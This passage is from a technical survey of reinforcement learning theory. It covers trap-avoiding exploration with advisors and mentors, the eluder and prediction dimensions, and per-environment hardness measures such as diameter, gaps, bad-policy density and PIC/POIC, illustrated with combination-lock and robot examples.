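The problem is very regular, with two states, two actions and no randomness. A simplicity prior does not help, because the two worlds are mirror images with equally short descriptions. Optimism makes things worse, because a robot that has survived the left door would still give the untried right door a higher score and go through it. If the robot were reset each day, it would lose one day's reward.

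*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a general result about agents whose behaviour approaches the optimum in every environment of a broad class. Such agents have to keep trying everything, so unless they receive nearly the maximum reward forever, they eventually either cause each conceivable event or make it impossible. One such event is the agent's own destruction, and the paper calls an agent incapacitated if it can no longer cause it.

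Kosoy's opponent in the forum exchange concluded that regret bounds are unrealistic for AGI, because in the real world "no actions are recoverable". Kosoy replied that a bound averaged over a prior requires only some actions to be approximately recoverable. Bounds for environments without traps are still useful as a sanity test, since an algorithm that fails even there is a poor candidate. This seems right, but passing the test does not show that an algorithm is safe to use where traps exist.

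*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* addresses the problem more directly by letting the agent hand over some of its decisions to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must have at least a small probability ε of choosing the best long-term action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which is true. It draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If not, the action could be a trap, so the agent delegates.

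In the two-door example, the robot needs to delegate only once. Each door is a trap under one of the hypotheses, so the robot delegates to the advisor on the first day. It sees the advisor go left, rules out the second hypothesis and acts alone from then on.

In general, if the agent discounts later rewards so that roughly the next n steps matter, its regret is of order n^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order n^(1/4). For a hundred million steps, that is about a million units of reward and a hundred delegations, ignoring constant factors. But the omitted factors grow quickly with the number of hypotheses N, and the regret guarantee is empty until n exceeds about N⁶, which is 10^18 steps for a thousand hypotheses. The advisor does not have to be good at the task. On a row of slot machines, which has no traps, an advisor that chooses at random satisfies both conditions, so an agent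 that always delegated would learn nothing useful.

Without an advisor, an agent can still maximise its expected reward under a prior. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* points out that this goal, unlike low regret, remains well defined when there are traps, although computing the best policy is a separate problem. A robot that is 90 percent sure the left door is safe goes left, with an expected reward of 900 units and a one in ten chance of ending up in the pit.

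Plaut and colleagues drop the list of hypotheses. Their agent faces a series of situations, may ask a mentor what to do, and tries to maximise the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all of them. This goal is far more demanding than ordinary low regret, since regret of order √K allows about a thousand outright mistakes in a million rounds. The agent assumes that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is probably safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same idea to an existing learning algorithm, which acts on its own in familiar states and asks for help elsewhere.

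Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero, provided the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Under the similarity assumption alone, there are cases where the mentor is perfectly safe but any agent that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

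## Why a short description does not make an environment easy to learn

Kosoy expects a generally intelligent agent to follow a simplicity prior, which favours environments with short descriptions. Many of these environments are slow to learn. For example, a combination lock with 30 binary choices takes 30 bits to describe, plus a short program for how the lock works, but opening it can take 2^30 trials, about a billion.

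### Thirty bits, a billion trials

As in the earlier tree version, a wrong action in this lock has no visible effect, so a failed trial rules out only one code. A trial with two possible outcomes can give at most one bit of information, but the first trial gives only about 3 × 10^−8 bits on average, because the learner is almost certain in advance that it will fail.

A learner makes far fewer errors when it only has to predict. Suppose someone who knows the code opens the lock while the learner watches and tries to predict each move. The learner makes at most 30 errors and then knows the code. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives the general reason: every error in sequence prediction at least halves the weight of the remaining hypotheses, whereas an error by an agent that acts may eliminate only one. Thirty halvings reduce 2^30 equally weighted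 hypotheses to one. For much the same reason, the number of examples needed in supervised learning grows only logarithmically with the number of hypotheses, since every example tests all of them at once.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses a similar lock to show that no useful guarantee can depend on description length alone. In the paper's example, only one of many outputs earns a reward. For any learner, there is an environment of this kind in which it makes about 2^ℓ errors, where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment.

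A guarantee of 2^ℓ trials can still become useful once the learner has enough information from other sources, because ℓ then falls to the number of bits still missing. For example, a learner that finds a note with 27 of the 30 choices has only three bits missing, so it needs at most 2^3 = 8 trials.

How hard the lock is to learn depends far more on its layout than on the length of its code. The chain version also has a 30-bit code, but an optimistic learner opens it by the 31st episode.

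### Ruling out environments one at a time

The lock is not a freak case. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that knows only that its environment is one of N candidates. The candidates can be anything at all, and what happens next may depend on the entire history. There are no episodes. Instead, the learner discounts later rewards, so that roughly the next H steps matter. With probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm, called MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning), is more than ε short of optimal for at most about

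(N H³ / ε²) × log²(NH / (δε))

steps, leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. The number of candidates itself appears here, where supervised learning would have its logarithm.

MERL keeps a list of the candidates it has not yet ruled out. At each decision, it considers the policies that are optimal for some candidate on the list and finds the one whose predicted reward differs most between two candidates. If the difference exceeds ε/4, MERL follows that policy for H × ln(8H/ε) steps, which is usually several times H, and records how far the actual discounted reward was from each prediction. It drops a candidate once the accumulated error is too large to be chance. Otherwise, it hardly matters which candidate is true, so MERL takes the action that is best for the first one on the list. MERL tests predictions of total reward because a history in such an environment never occurs twice, so there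 are no transition frequencies to estimate.

The factor N arises because each test involves only two candidates. At least one of the two predictions is wrong by more than ε/8, but the total discounted reward can vary by as much as H, so it takes on the order of H²/ε² tests to expose a wrong candidate. Each test lasts H steps times a logarithmic factor. In the worst case MERL has to do this separately for every candidate, which makes NH³/ε² steps in all, up to logarithmic factors. (The hard part of the proof is that MERL cannot tell which of the two predictions was the wrong one.)

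No algorithm can do much better in general. Lattimore and colleagues construct N environments with N actions, and in each environment a different action is slightly better than the rest. Trying one action gives no information about the others, so every algorithm needs on the order of (NH³/ε²) log(1/δ) steps.

For many familiar classes, however, the bound is far too pessimistic. A deterministic environment with ten states and two actions has a table of 20 entries, each with ten possible values. There are 10^20 such tables, nearly 100 billion times the number of 30-choice codes. Yet a learner with simulator access needs only 20 observations to identify the right table, because each observation rules out nine-tenths of those that remain. Lattimore and colleagues note that, for finite MDPs, their bound grows exponentially with the number of states, although the true dependence is at most quadratic.

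Their result extends to an infinite class if a finite number of small groups of similar environments covers it, and N then becomes the number of groups. The class of all computable environments has no such cover, and no algorithm has a finite guarantee that holds across the whole class.

### Averaging over short programs

A universal simplicity prior covers every computable environment. It replaces the worst case with an average, in which an environment whose program has ℓ bits gets a weight of about 2^−ℓ. Each lock with a long code therefore has very little weight, which might suggest that such locks hardly matter.

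Kosoy explains why they still do. Take a short program that runs a lock, and attach an arbitrary n-bit string as its code. This gives 2^n environments. Each additional bit halves the weight of a single environment but doubles their number, so their combined weight stays at about 2^−p, where p is the length of the program without the code. (This ignores the few bits needed to state n.)

If p were only 10, locks with 30-bit codes would have a combined weight of about one in a thousand. A learner facing one of them fails about half a billion times on average before it finds the code. If each opening earns a reward of 1 and there are enough episodes to find the code, these locks alone add about 500,000 to the average regret. Each additional bit in the code doubles that figure.

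Part of the problem is that regret compares the learner with an agent that knows the true environment, which here includes the code. Kosoy proposes a comparison with an agent that knows less. To define what this agent knows, Kosoy splits an environment's description into a program and the data it reads, choosing the shortest program for which the two together are still about as short as possible. Kosoy calls this program the environment's "sophisticated core" and groups together all environments that share it. The agent then knows that it faces a lock but not which code opens it. Although this doesn't reduce the time needed to open the lock, it seems a fairer test of a learner and might lead to better regret bounds.

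### When one answer settles another

The ten-state table is easy to learn because the learner can ask about its entries one by one, and each answer applies to a huge number of tables. The eluder dimension measures how well a learner can learn this way. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) introduced it for problems without states, where the learner chooses among actions whose rewards may be related.

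Let F be the hypothesis class, here a set of functions that each assign an answer to every query. A query x is ε-dependent on earlier queries x₁, …, xₙ if any two functions f and g in F that satisfy

(f(x₁) − g(x₁))² + … + (f(xₙ) − g(xₙ))² ≤ ε²

also differ by at most ε at x. In other words, hypotheses that nearly agree on the earlier queries must nearly agree on this one. The eluder dimension at tolerance ε is the length of the longest sequence of queries in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, no query is ε′-dependent on those before it. *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes it as a measure of how easily a learner can explore the class.

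The two 30-choice locks illustrate the count. In the chain, each query is about whether a given action is right in a given state. The answer for one action settles the other action in that state but gives no information about other states. The longest sequence of unsettled queries therefore has one query per state, so the dimension is 30.

In the tree, a query is a complete code, and the answer is 1 if it opens the lock and 0 otherwise. As long as two untried codes remain, either could be the right one, so the learner can't predict the answer for either. The learner must fail 2^30 − 1 times before it knows the last answer without asking. The dimension is therefore 2^30 − 1, although the tree has the same number of hypotheses as the chain.

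A standard measure from supervised learning, the VC dimension, does not capture this difference. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of queries that its hypotheses can label in every possible combination of yes and no. For the tree it is only 1, because no hypothesis labels more than one code yes. Osband and Van Roy note that a class learnable in constant time in supervised learning may take arbitrarily long to learn to control well. Russo and Van Roy give an extreme example, a dial with a continuous range of positions, only one of which earns a reward. If that position is equally likely to be anywhere on the dial, every algorithm's expected reward is zero in every round.

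The tolerance matters when answers are approximate. Suppose the quality of an oven's bread is a straight-line function of a dial that runs from 0 to 100. Exact answers at any two settings determine the line. But two lines can agree at 50, differ by ε at 51, and differ by 50ε at 0, so nearly exact answers at 50 and 51 don't determine the answer at 0 with the same accuracy. Nearly exact answers at 0 and 100 do determine the answer at every setting in between nearly exactly.

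Osband and Van Roy bound the eluder dimension of linear functions with p features and n outputs by about np, up to logarithmic factors, however many queries are possible. If the output then passes through a fixed curve, the bound is multiplied by r², where r is the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its shallowest. For a curve that is almost flat except for a sudden jump, r is very large, so the bound is of little use. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) observes that researchers know little about when the dimension is small outside tabular classes and linear ones like these.

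### Regret without counting states

Osband and Van Roy used the eluder dimension to bound the regret of posterior sampling, which plans each episode for an environment drawn from the learner's current beliefs. Over K episodes of H steps, the expected regret from not knowing the transitions is of order

L √(d_K d_E HK),

up to logarithmic factors and the size of the noise. Learning the rewards adds a similar term without L. Here d_E is the eluder dimension, and d_K, the Kolmogorov dimension, describes how quickly the number of functions needed to approximate the class grows as the permitted error shrinks. The factor L limits how much the expected future reward can change when the average next state changes slightly. The numbers of states and actions do not appear.

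The proof resembles the one for optimism. Given the data so far, the sampled environment and the true one have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected loss in an episode is therefore the expected difference between what the chosen policy would earn in the sampled environment and what it earns in the real one. This loss can be large only if the policy visits states and actions where the predictions of plausible hypotheses still differ. The eluder dimension d_E limits how often they can differ by more than ε to at most about (β/ε² + H) d_E times, where β measures how loosely a hypothesis may fit the data and still count as plausible.

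For a finite class of N hypotheses, β grows with log N, so log N replaces d_K in the regret bound. The bound therefore has separate factors for the description length (log N) and the amount of exploration needed (d_E). For the 30-choice tree lock, log N is only about 21, while d_E is about a billion.

A system with infinitely many states can have a small dimension. In linear-quadratic control, for example, the state consists of n continuous quantities, such as positions and speeds. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the costs are quadratic. Osband and Van Roy obtain a regret of order n²√(HK), multiplied by factors that depend on the size of the states, the noise and the costs.

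They assume that the learner can draw exactly from its updated beliefs and can find a near-optimal policy for the environment it draws, and either step may take a great deal of computation. The factor L can also be large if small differences in state have large consequences, as they do near the edge of a cliff. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* proves a regret bound for learners that estimate values without modelling the transitions. It too depends on the eluder dimension, this time of a class of value functions. (The later Bellman-eluder dimension applies the same idea to errors in value estimates.)

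### A board with 2^100 states

Kosoy adapted the eluder dimension to deterministic environments, where a single observation gives the exact answer to a query. A query is a state and an action, and its answer is the next state and the reward. A query is unsettled if two hypotheses both fit every answer recorded so far but predict different answers to it. The adapted version, called the prediction dimension, is the length of the longest record in which every query was unsettled when the learner asked it. It is at most SA and always smaller than the number of hypotheses. The tree lock has 2^30 hypotheses and a dimension of 2^30 − 1, the largest that the second limit allows.

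If the prediction dimension is D, a learner can keep the number of episodes that are worse than optimal to at most D. Suppose that before each episode it picks, from all the hypotheses that fit its data, the one that allows the highest total reward, and then follows the best plan for that hypothesis. If everything happens as the hypothesis predicts, the episode is optimal, because the true environment also fits the data and so cannot allow a higher total reward. If something else happens, the learner has made a query whose answer its data did not determine, which can happen at most D times.

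Kosoy's example of a large environment with a small dimension is a cellular automaton, a board of cells that all change at once according to one local rule. The next condition of each cell depends on the action and on the current conditions of the cells in its neighbourhood. The reward is an average, over all cells, of a number that depends on the neighbourhood. The learner knows which cells are neighbours but not the rule or the rewards. If C is the set of conditions a cell can be in, |M| the number of cells in a neighbourhood and A the number of actions, then

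D ≤ |C|^|M| × (A + 1).

For cells that are on or off, neighbourhoods of nine cells (a cell and the eight around it) and four actions, this is 2^9 × 5 = 2,560. A 10 by 10 board has 2^100 states. Enlarging it to 100 by 100 raises the number of states to 2^10,000 but leaves the bound on D unchanged.

The bound has one part for the rule and one for the rewards. A nine-cell neighbourhood can have 512 patterns, so with four actions the rule has 2,048 entries. If the learner's observations do not yet determine the next board, at least one cell must have a combination of pattern and action that the learner has not seen. Observing the next board fills in that entry, so this can happen at most 2,048 times. Each observed reward gives a linear equation in 512 unknown numbers, one for each pattern, and at most 512 such equations can be independent.

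The next table assumes that these 512 numbers are each 0 or 1.

| Class of environments | Bits needed to pick one out | Prediction dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Tree lock, 30 choices | 30 | about a billion |
| Chain lock, 30 choices | 30 | 30 |
| Any deterministic table, ten states and two actions (rewards known) | about 66 | 20 |
| Cellular automaton, four actions | 2,560 | at most 2,560 |

Kosoy's regret bound is for posterior sampling and depends on the prior as well as on D. If the prior has entropy E, the bound over roughly K episodes is of order H√(DEK). It becomes smaller if the prior concentrates on a few environments, whereas Osband and Van Roy's bound is the same for every prior over a given set. If an episode's expected loss is a fraction x of the maximum, the episode must provide at least on the order of x²/D bits of information, and the total information cannot exceed E. When D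 is a billion, as for the tree lock, an episode that fails completely may provide almost no information.

The entropy bound is loose for the automaton when all rules are equally likely. Ignoring constant factors, it guarantees an average loss below 10 percent of the maximum only after about 650 million episodes, compared with 25,600 for the optimistic learner. Both numbers are still far smaller than 2^100.

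These results depend on the strong assumptions that the environment is deterministic and that the true rule is among the hypotheses. Without resets, the environment must also have no traps, and Kosoy's bound then grows like n^(2/3) over n steps instead of √n. Kosoy later used Osband and Van Roy's technique to recover √n, up to a logarithmic factor, for environments with randomness and no resets, under a stronger condition against traps. That bound is useless for an automaton whose cells all change at once, because it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the board. Kosoy avoids this by splitting each time step into smaller steps that set the cells one at a time.

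The rule must also be truly local. With neighbourhoods of 25 cells, the bound on D rises from 2,560 to about 168 million.

Kosoy regards full observation as the least realistic assumption in the example, and learning can be much harder without it. If 30 cells are hidden from the learner and start every episode in the same unknown pattern, they can hold the code of a lock. Even a learner that knows the rule perfectly may then need a billion trials to find the code.

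## Measuring how hard a single environment is

The eluder dimension describes a class of environments. A class with only one member has dimension zero, because a learner that knows the class has nothing left to learn. To compare two games or robots, theorists instead assume a tabular learner that does not know the transitions or rewards, and look for properties of the environment that determine how long it takes to learn. The best-known properties are how long it takes to get from one state to another, how much worse the wrong action is, and how much the value of the next state varies.

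### Distance, gaps and variance

The diameter is the average length of the longest journey between two states when the agent takes the best route:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of [ min over π of T^π(s → s′) ],

where T^π(s → s′) is the average number of steps that policy π takes to get from s to s′. For the robot with a dock, a corridor and a depot, the longest journey is from the dock to the depot, if we let it run without restarting. Each attempt takes two steps and succeeds with probability 0.8, so D = 2/0.8 = 2.5.

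*Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) concludes that the diameter captures how hard it is to reach states but barely captures how hard it is to estimate values, since it does not depend on the rewards. The diameter can also be large because of states that don't matter. If the robot could enter a worthless storeroom only once in a thousand tries, the diameter would exceed 1,000 steps, but the best policy would not change.

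The suboptimality gap of an action is the value lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards:

Δ(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a).

For the robot, waiting in the dock at step 1 has a gap of 0.82 − 0.30 = 0.52. Gaps capture part of the difficulty of estimation because they determine how precise an estimate must be to rank the actions correctly.

The environmental norm captures another part, the noise in the estimates. Maillard, Mann and Mannor, in *How hard is my MDP?*, define it as the largest standard deviation, over all states and actions, of the optimal value of the next state:

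C = max over s, a of √( Var[V*(s′)] ), where s′ is the random next state.

The robot's next state is random only when it goes from the corridor. At step 2, the next state is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and 0.1 otherwise, so the standard deviation of its value is √(0.8 × 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.36.

The norm can be small in a very unpredictable environment. If every action leads to a random state but all states pay the same, the norm is zero, and the learner has no need to know the transition probabilities. Maillard and colleagues computed the norm for six standard test problems. In one called Red Herring, V* varied by 18 across the states, but the norm was only 4.7. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, the figures were 20 and 1.3. (They had added noise to the car's movement.)

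The noise matters because, as *Bad-Policy Density* (Abel, Allen and colleagues, 2021) points out, the norm is zero for every deterministic environment. That includes both hundred-step combination locks. The other two measures do not distinguish the locks either. In both locks, an agent that knows the layout can reach any state within two episodes, and every wrong action that matters has a gap of 1. Yet only the chain lock is easy for an optimistic learner, because the tree lock has far more states. These measures can therefore refine a bound based on S and A but cannot replace it.

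None of the three measures captures the difficulty of generalizing. Each has the same value for every version of the platform game that Dubey and colleagues redrew.

### Sixty trials or ten thousand

Suppose a second robot is identical to the first, except that waiting in its depot earns 0.4 per step instead of 1. The two environments have the same size and diameter. Leaving the dock at step 1 is now worth 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. This is still better than waiting, which is worth 0.30, but the gap has shrunk from 0.52 to 0.04.

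If a robot already knows what to do after its first move, it needs about 16/Δ² episodes with each first move to find out which is better. An episode contains three rewards, each with a standard deviation of about 1, so its total has a standard deviation of about √3. After n episodes with each first move, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about √(6/n). To rank the moves correctly with 95 percent confidence, the gap Δ must be at least 1.64 times this, which gives n ≈ 16/Δ².

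| | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at step 1 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Episodes needed with each first move | about 60 | about 10,000 |
| Reward lost in the episodes with the wrong move | about 30 | about 400 |

The number of episodes grows like 1/Δ², but each wrong move loses only Δ in reward, so the total lost reward grows like 1/Δ. This is why regret bounds contain inverse gaps, while sample complexity bounds contain their squares.

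Small gaps do no harm if the learner only needs a nearly optimal policy. The second robot loses 0.04 per episode if it never leaves the dock, so for a tolerance of 0.05 it has nothing to learn. The "gap-visitation complexity" of Wagenmaker and colleagues takes this into account and also includes the difficulty of reaching states. For each state and action at a given step, it uses the smaller of

1/(wΔ²) and W²/(wε²),

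where w is the probability that the exploring policy takes that action in that state, W is the highest probability with which any policy reaches the state, and ε is the tolerance. The measure takes the worst of these values for the best exploring policy, then adds up the results for all H steps. A state that is hard to reach raises the first quantity, but it also has a small W, which limits the second. Conserva and Rauber regard this combination as a step towards a complete measure of difficulty. However, nobody can compute it efficiently, and it applies only to environments with a fixed horizon.

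### Regret that adapts to the environment

A learner usually doesn't know any of these quantities in advance. Some earlier algorithms needed an upper bound on the range of V* as an input. Setting it too high made the regret larger than necessary, and setting it too low could make the algorithm fail.

Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, removed this requirement for episodic environments whose rules are the same at every step. Let σ² be the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of the variance of the reward plus the variance of V* at the next state. Their algorithm, EULER, has regret of order

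σ√(SAHK) + S^(3/2) A H² (√S + √H),

up to logarithmic factors, without knowing σ. It also keeps the usual worst-case guarantee, whose main term is √(H²SAK).

EULER is an optimistic algorithm whose bonus depends on the variance of its own value estimates. Early on, those estimates are inaccurate, and so is the variance computed from them. EULER therefore keeps an overestimate and an underestimate of V* for every state, and enlarges the bonus more when the two are further apart. As visits accumulate, this correction shrinks faster than the rest of the bonus, so the bonus eventually becomes about as large as it would be if the learner knew the true variance.

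The paper's example is a chain of N states with episodes of N steps, where the only worthwhile reward is 1, at the far end. Each move to the right fails with probability about 1/N. The value of the next state is therefore usually about 1 and much lower about once in N moves, so its variance is at most of order 1/N. Putting σ² = 1/N and S = H = N into the main term gives √(NAK), whereas the worst-case term is √(N³AK), which is 100 times larger for a chain of 100 states.

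The improvement applies only to very long runs. For this chain with two actions, the second term of the bound is about 4 × 10^8, and it remains larger than the first until about 8 × 10^14 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The size of the second term may reflect a weakness of the proof rather than the algorithm, since Zanette and Brunskill did not try to adapt that term to the environment. For deterministic environments, where σ = 0, a separate analysis gives a regret of order SAH², which grows only logarithmically with K.

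Gaps also lead to logarithmic growth, even in environments with randomness. Earlier bounds of this kind held only after a very large number of steps, or depended on quantities like the diameter. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, proved that a slightly modified EULER has regret of order

( sum of H³/Δ(s, a) + H³Z/Δ_min ) × log K

plus a start-up cost that is polynomial in S, A and H. The sum covers the actions that are never optimal in their state, Δ_min is the smallest gap above zero, and Z is the number of state-action pairs that are optimal at some step, often about S. While K is too small for the logarithmic bound to be useful, the same algorithm has the usual √K guarantee.

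In some environments, regret must scale with the sum of inverse gaps. For any list of gaps that are not too large, Simchowitz and Jamieson construct an environment with those gaps in which every reasonable algorithm eventually has regret of order H² log K times that sum.

Optimism itself causes the Z/Δ_min term. In a two-step environment where one state has a tiny gap ε and all the others have gaps of at least ½, the inverse gaps add up to roughly S + 1/ε, but the optimistic algorithms known at the time had regret of about S/ε because optimism made them explore too much. With a hundred states and ε = 0.0001, the sum is about ten thousand and the regret is about a million, before constants and logarithms.

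### A tree where the sum is wrong

The sum of inverse gaps can be far smaller or far larger than the regret of even the best possible algorithm. Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric (2021) show both errors on a binary tree in *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs*. The learner knows the layout, starts at the root and chooses left or right until it reaches a leaf, where it takes one last action. Every reward is noisy, with an average of zero except for one action at one leaf, where the average is ε.

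With ten levels and two actions, only ten wrong actions have a gap above zero, one at each state on the way to the reward, including the leaf. Each has a gap of ε, so the sum of inverse gaps is 10/ε. In every other state, both actions are worth nothing, so their gaps are zero and they add nothing to the sum. But the learner still has to visit the other leaves to check that none gives a reward above ε. Each visit adds ε to the regret, and ruling out one action at one leaf takes on the order of 1/ε² visits. The true regret is therefore at least of order (SA/ε) log K, which is (2,046/ε) log K for this tree. The sum grows linearly with the number of levels, while the true regret grows exponentially.

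Tirinzoni and colleagues then add a second, larger reward κ in the other half of the tree. This makes the problem easier. Once the learner has estimated all the rewards to within κ/2, it can ignore the half containing ε without finding out where ε is. The unavoidable regret is now at most 12SA/κ × log K. However, the sum still includes the small gaps in the ignored half, so it is at least 9/ε. If κ = 1 and ε is a millionth, the sum exceeds 9 million, while 12SA/κ is about 25,000. Reducing ε further increases the sum without limit but doesn't make the problem any harder. The standard optimistic algorithm UCBVI achieves regret of order SA/κ here, apart from powers of H and the logarithm.

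The same thing happens on a small scale with the first robot. Going from the dock at step 2 has a gap of 0.2, which adds 5 to the sum, but a robot following the optimal policy is never in the dock at step 2.

Tirinzoni and colleagues also show that the sum is reliable if the optimal policy has some chance of visiting every state at every step. The unavoidable regret is then at most log K times the sum of 2H²/Δ. A learner that mostly acts well passes through every state anyway, so it only has to try the other actions when it gets there. The tree is at the opposite extreme, because its optimal policy visits only one state per level.

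### Measures against measured regret

Conserva and Rauber compared the measures with the regret of a learner tuned separately for each environment. In one set of grid environments, the agent could turn or move forward, and a few positions gave a reward. As the researchers raised the probability that the agent's action would have no effect, the agent took longer to get where it was trying to go, so the diameter rose steeply. The learner's regret also rose, but less than the diameter, because neighbouring states now had similar values, which made estimation easier. This similarity also lowered the environmental norm, so anyone using the norm alone would have concluded that the environments were getting easier.

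They therefore built a benchmark, Colosseum, with 20 tabular environments in each of four settings, chosen to cover different combinations of diameter and norm. In one setting without episodes, an optimistic algorithm that performed well overall had higher regret where both measures were higher. The regret of posterior sampling appeared to depend more on the norm, but the evidence for this is weaker because the algorithm often reached its ten-minute computing limit before completing a quarter of its 500,000 steps.

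The researchers also tested four learners based on neural networks. The diameter affected the best learner more than the norm did, while the norm had the larger effect on the other three. These learners received a simple description of each state, such as its coordinates on the grid, so the tests left out most of the difficulty of learning from images. The later Pharos study examines that difficulty.

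### Counting bad policies

All these measures require the transition probabilities or V*, which are rarely available for a large environment. A cruder approach is to check how many arbitrary policies perform well. Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies that always choose the same action in a given state. They define bad-policy density as the share of these policies whose value from the starting state is at or below a threshold τ.

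The first robot has eight such policies. With four of them it waits in the dock and earns 0.3, with one it goes to the depot, waits there and earns 0.8 on average, and with the other three it earns nothing. For τ = 0.5, seven of the eight policies are bad, so the density is 0.875, but for τ = 0.2 only three are bad and the density is 0.375. Abel and colleagues list this dependence on the threshold as a weakness of the measure and suggest plotting the density for every possible τ.

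The density determines how many policies a simple random search must test, on average, before it finds a good one. At a density of 0.875, the search needs eight draws on average, and S and A affect this number only through the density. Most learners do much better than random search. One policy in 2^100 succeeds in both hundred-step locks, so the easy lock and the hard one have the same density. Intermediate rewards can also speed up learning a great deal without changing the density.

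Computing the density of good policies exactly is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every environment unless P = NP. Testing a random sample of policies gives an estimate, but the estimate is not useful when good policies are very rare. If ten thousand sampled policies are all bad, the share of good ones could still be one in a million or one in 2^100.

### How much a policy's settings reveal

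Policy information capacity (PIC) is designed for environments too large for tables. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, define it as the mutual information between a policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and the total reward of an episode:

PIC = entropy of the reward over all policies − average entropy of the reward for a single policy.

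If half of all policies always earn 1 and the rest always earn 0, the policy completely determines the reward and PIC is 1 bit. If every policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the choice of policy makes no difference and PIC is zero. If only one policy in a thousand earns anything, PIC is also close to zero, at about 0.01 bits. A high PIC should therefore indicate an easy environment, in which policies differ clearly and consistently in reward.

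However, PIC counts differences between bad policies as much as differences between good ones. A variant called policy-optimal information capacity (POIC) gives more weight to differences near the highest possible reward, r_max. It replaces the reward r with a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability exp((r − r_max)/η), where researchers choose the scale η to maximize POIC.

Furuta and colleagues estimated both measures for 12 standard control problems, including balancing a pole and making a simulated humanoid walk. For each problem, they ran 56,000 untrained networks with random weights for 1,000 episodes each. They compared the results with the average scores of a range of trained algorithms. POIC had a correlation of 0.81 with these scores, compared with 0.37 for the variance of the rewards. PIC did less well than POIC. POIC's result is encouraging for a measure that involves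 no learning, but 12 problems is a small sample. Furuta and colleagues also warn that both measures depend on how one draws the random policies.

### One joint or two

The 12 problems differ in so many ways that nobody can be sure of their true order of difficulty. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) therefore introduces a test where the order is clear. A simulated robotic arm has to move its tip to a random target. There are three arms: one with a single joint and a length of 1 metre, one with a single joint and a length of 1.65 metres, and one with two joints and a total length of 1.65 metres. Each arm is tested with dense rewards, which improve steadily as the tip approaches the target, and with sparse rewards, which are −1 at every step unless the tip is within 5 centimetres of the target.

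Control theory predicts that the two-joint arm is the hardest and the short one-joint arm the easiest. Tests with a standard deep learning algorithm confirmed this order with both kinds of reward. The algorithm learned faster with dense rewards, and with sparse rewards it could not solve the two-joint task without an additional technique. The next table shows the two measures, estimated from 10,000 random policies. Higher values should mean easier tasks.

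| Arm | PIC, dense | PIC, sparse | POIC × 1,000, dense | POIC × 1,000, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint, 1 m | 4.005 | 0.085 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| One joint, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 0.071 | 4.11 | 1.20 |
| Two joints, 1.65 m | 4.200 | 0.046 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

With dense rewards, PIC exactly reverses the arms' order of difficulty, ranking the two-joint arm as the easiest. POIC correctly ranks the two-joint arm as the hardest but swaps the two one-joint arms. It also rates the two-joint arm as easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones. Within the sparse tasks, both measures rank the arms correctly.

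Nkhumise and colleagues suggest that random policies cover only a fixed and mostly poor part of the space of policies. With dense rewards, no random policy came close to the best possible average. A learning algorithm moves away from this region as it improves, so studying the region may not help much in predicting the rest of the algorithm's path.

PIC's errors may also come partly from how the researchers estimated it. They sorted the rewards into 100,000 bins but ran each policy for only about 500 episodes. The estimated entropy for one policy therefore cannot exceed ln 500, or 6.2, while the entropy for all policies together can approach ln 100,000, or 11.5. Even if all policies had identical reward distributions, the estimate could be as high as 5.3, which is more than any value in the table. Sparse rewards allow only 51 different totals in a 50-step episode, so 500 episodes are enough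 for a reasonable estimate, and PIC gives the right order in that case. This problem cannot explain POIC's errors, because POIC does not use bins.

Both measures are based on how complete policies perform, and in a long task almost every random policy performs poorly throughout. Measures based on lookahead instead use random play only to compare the actions available at the next step.

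## The effective horizon: when random exploration is enough

Two of the most widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and the deep Q-network (DQN), explore largely by chance. PPO trains a neural network that gives each action a probability, draws its actions from those probabilities, and makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected. DQN predicts Q-values and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from an occasional random one. Neither algorithm adds a bonus for visiting new states. In the worst case, random exploration takes on the order of A^H episodes. Yet PPO and DQN learn many games within a few million steps but fail completely on others of similar size. Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a property that separates the games these algorithms can learn from those they cannot.

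### Complete tables for 155 games

Most of the measures in the previous section require the full transition table, which nobody had for the games researchers commonly use as tests. For many games, even the number of states was unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic environments with complete tables. It contains 67 versions of Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of games with computer-generated levels) and 33 grid worlds from MiniGrid, where an agent must reach a goal and may need to pick up objects or open doors first.

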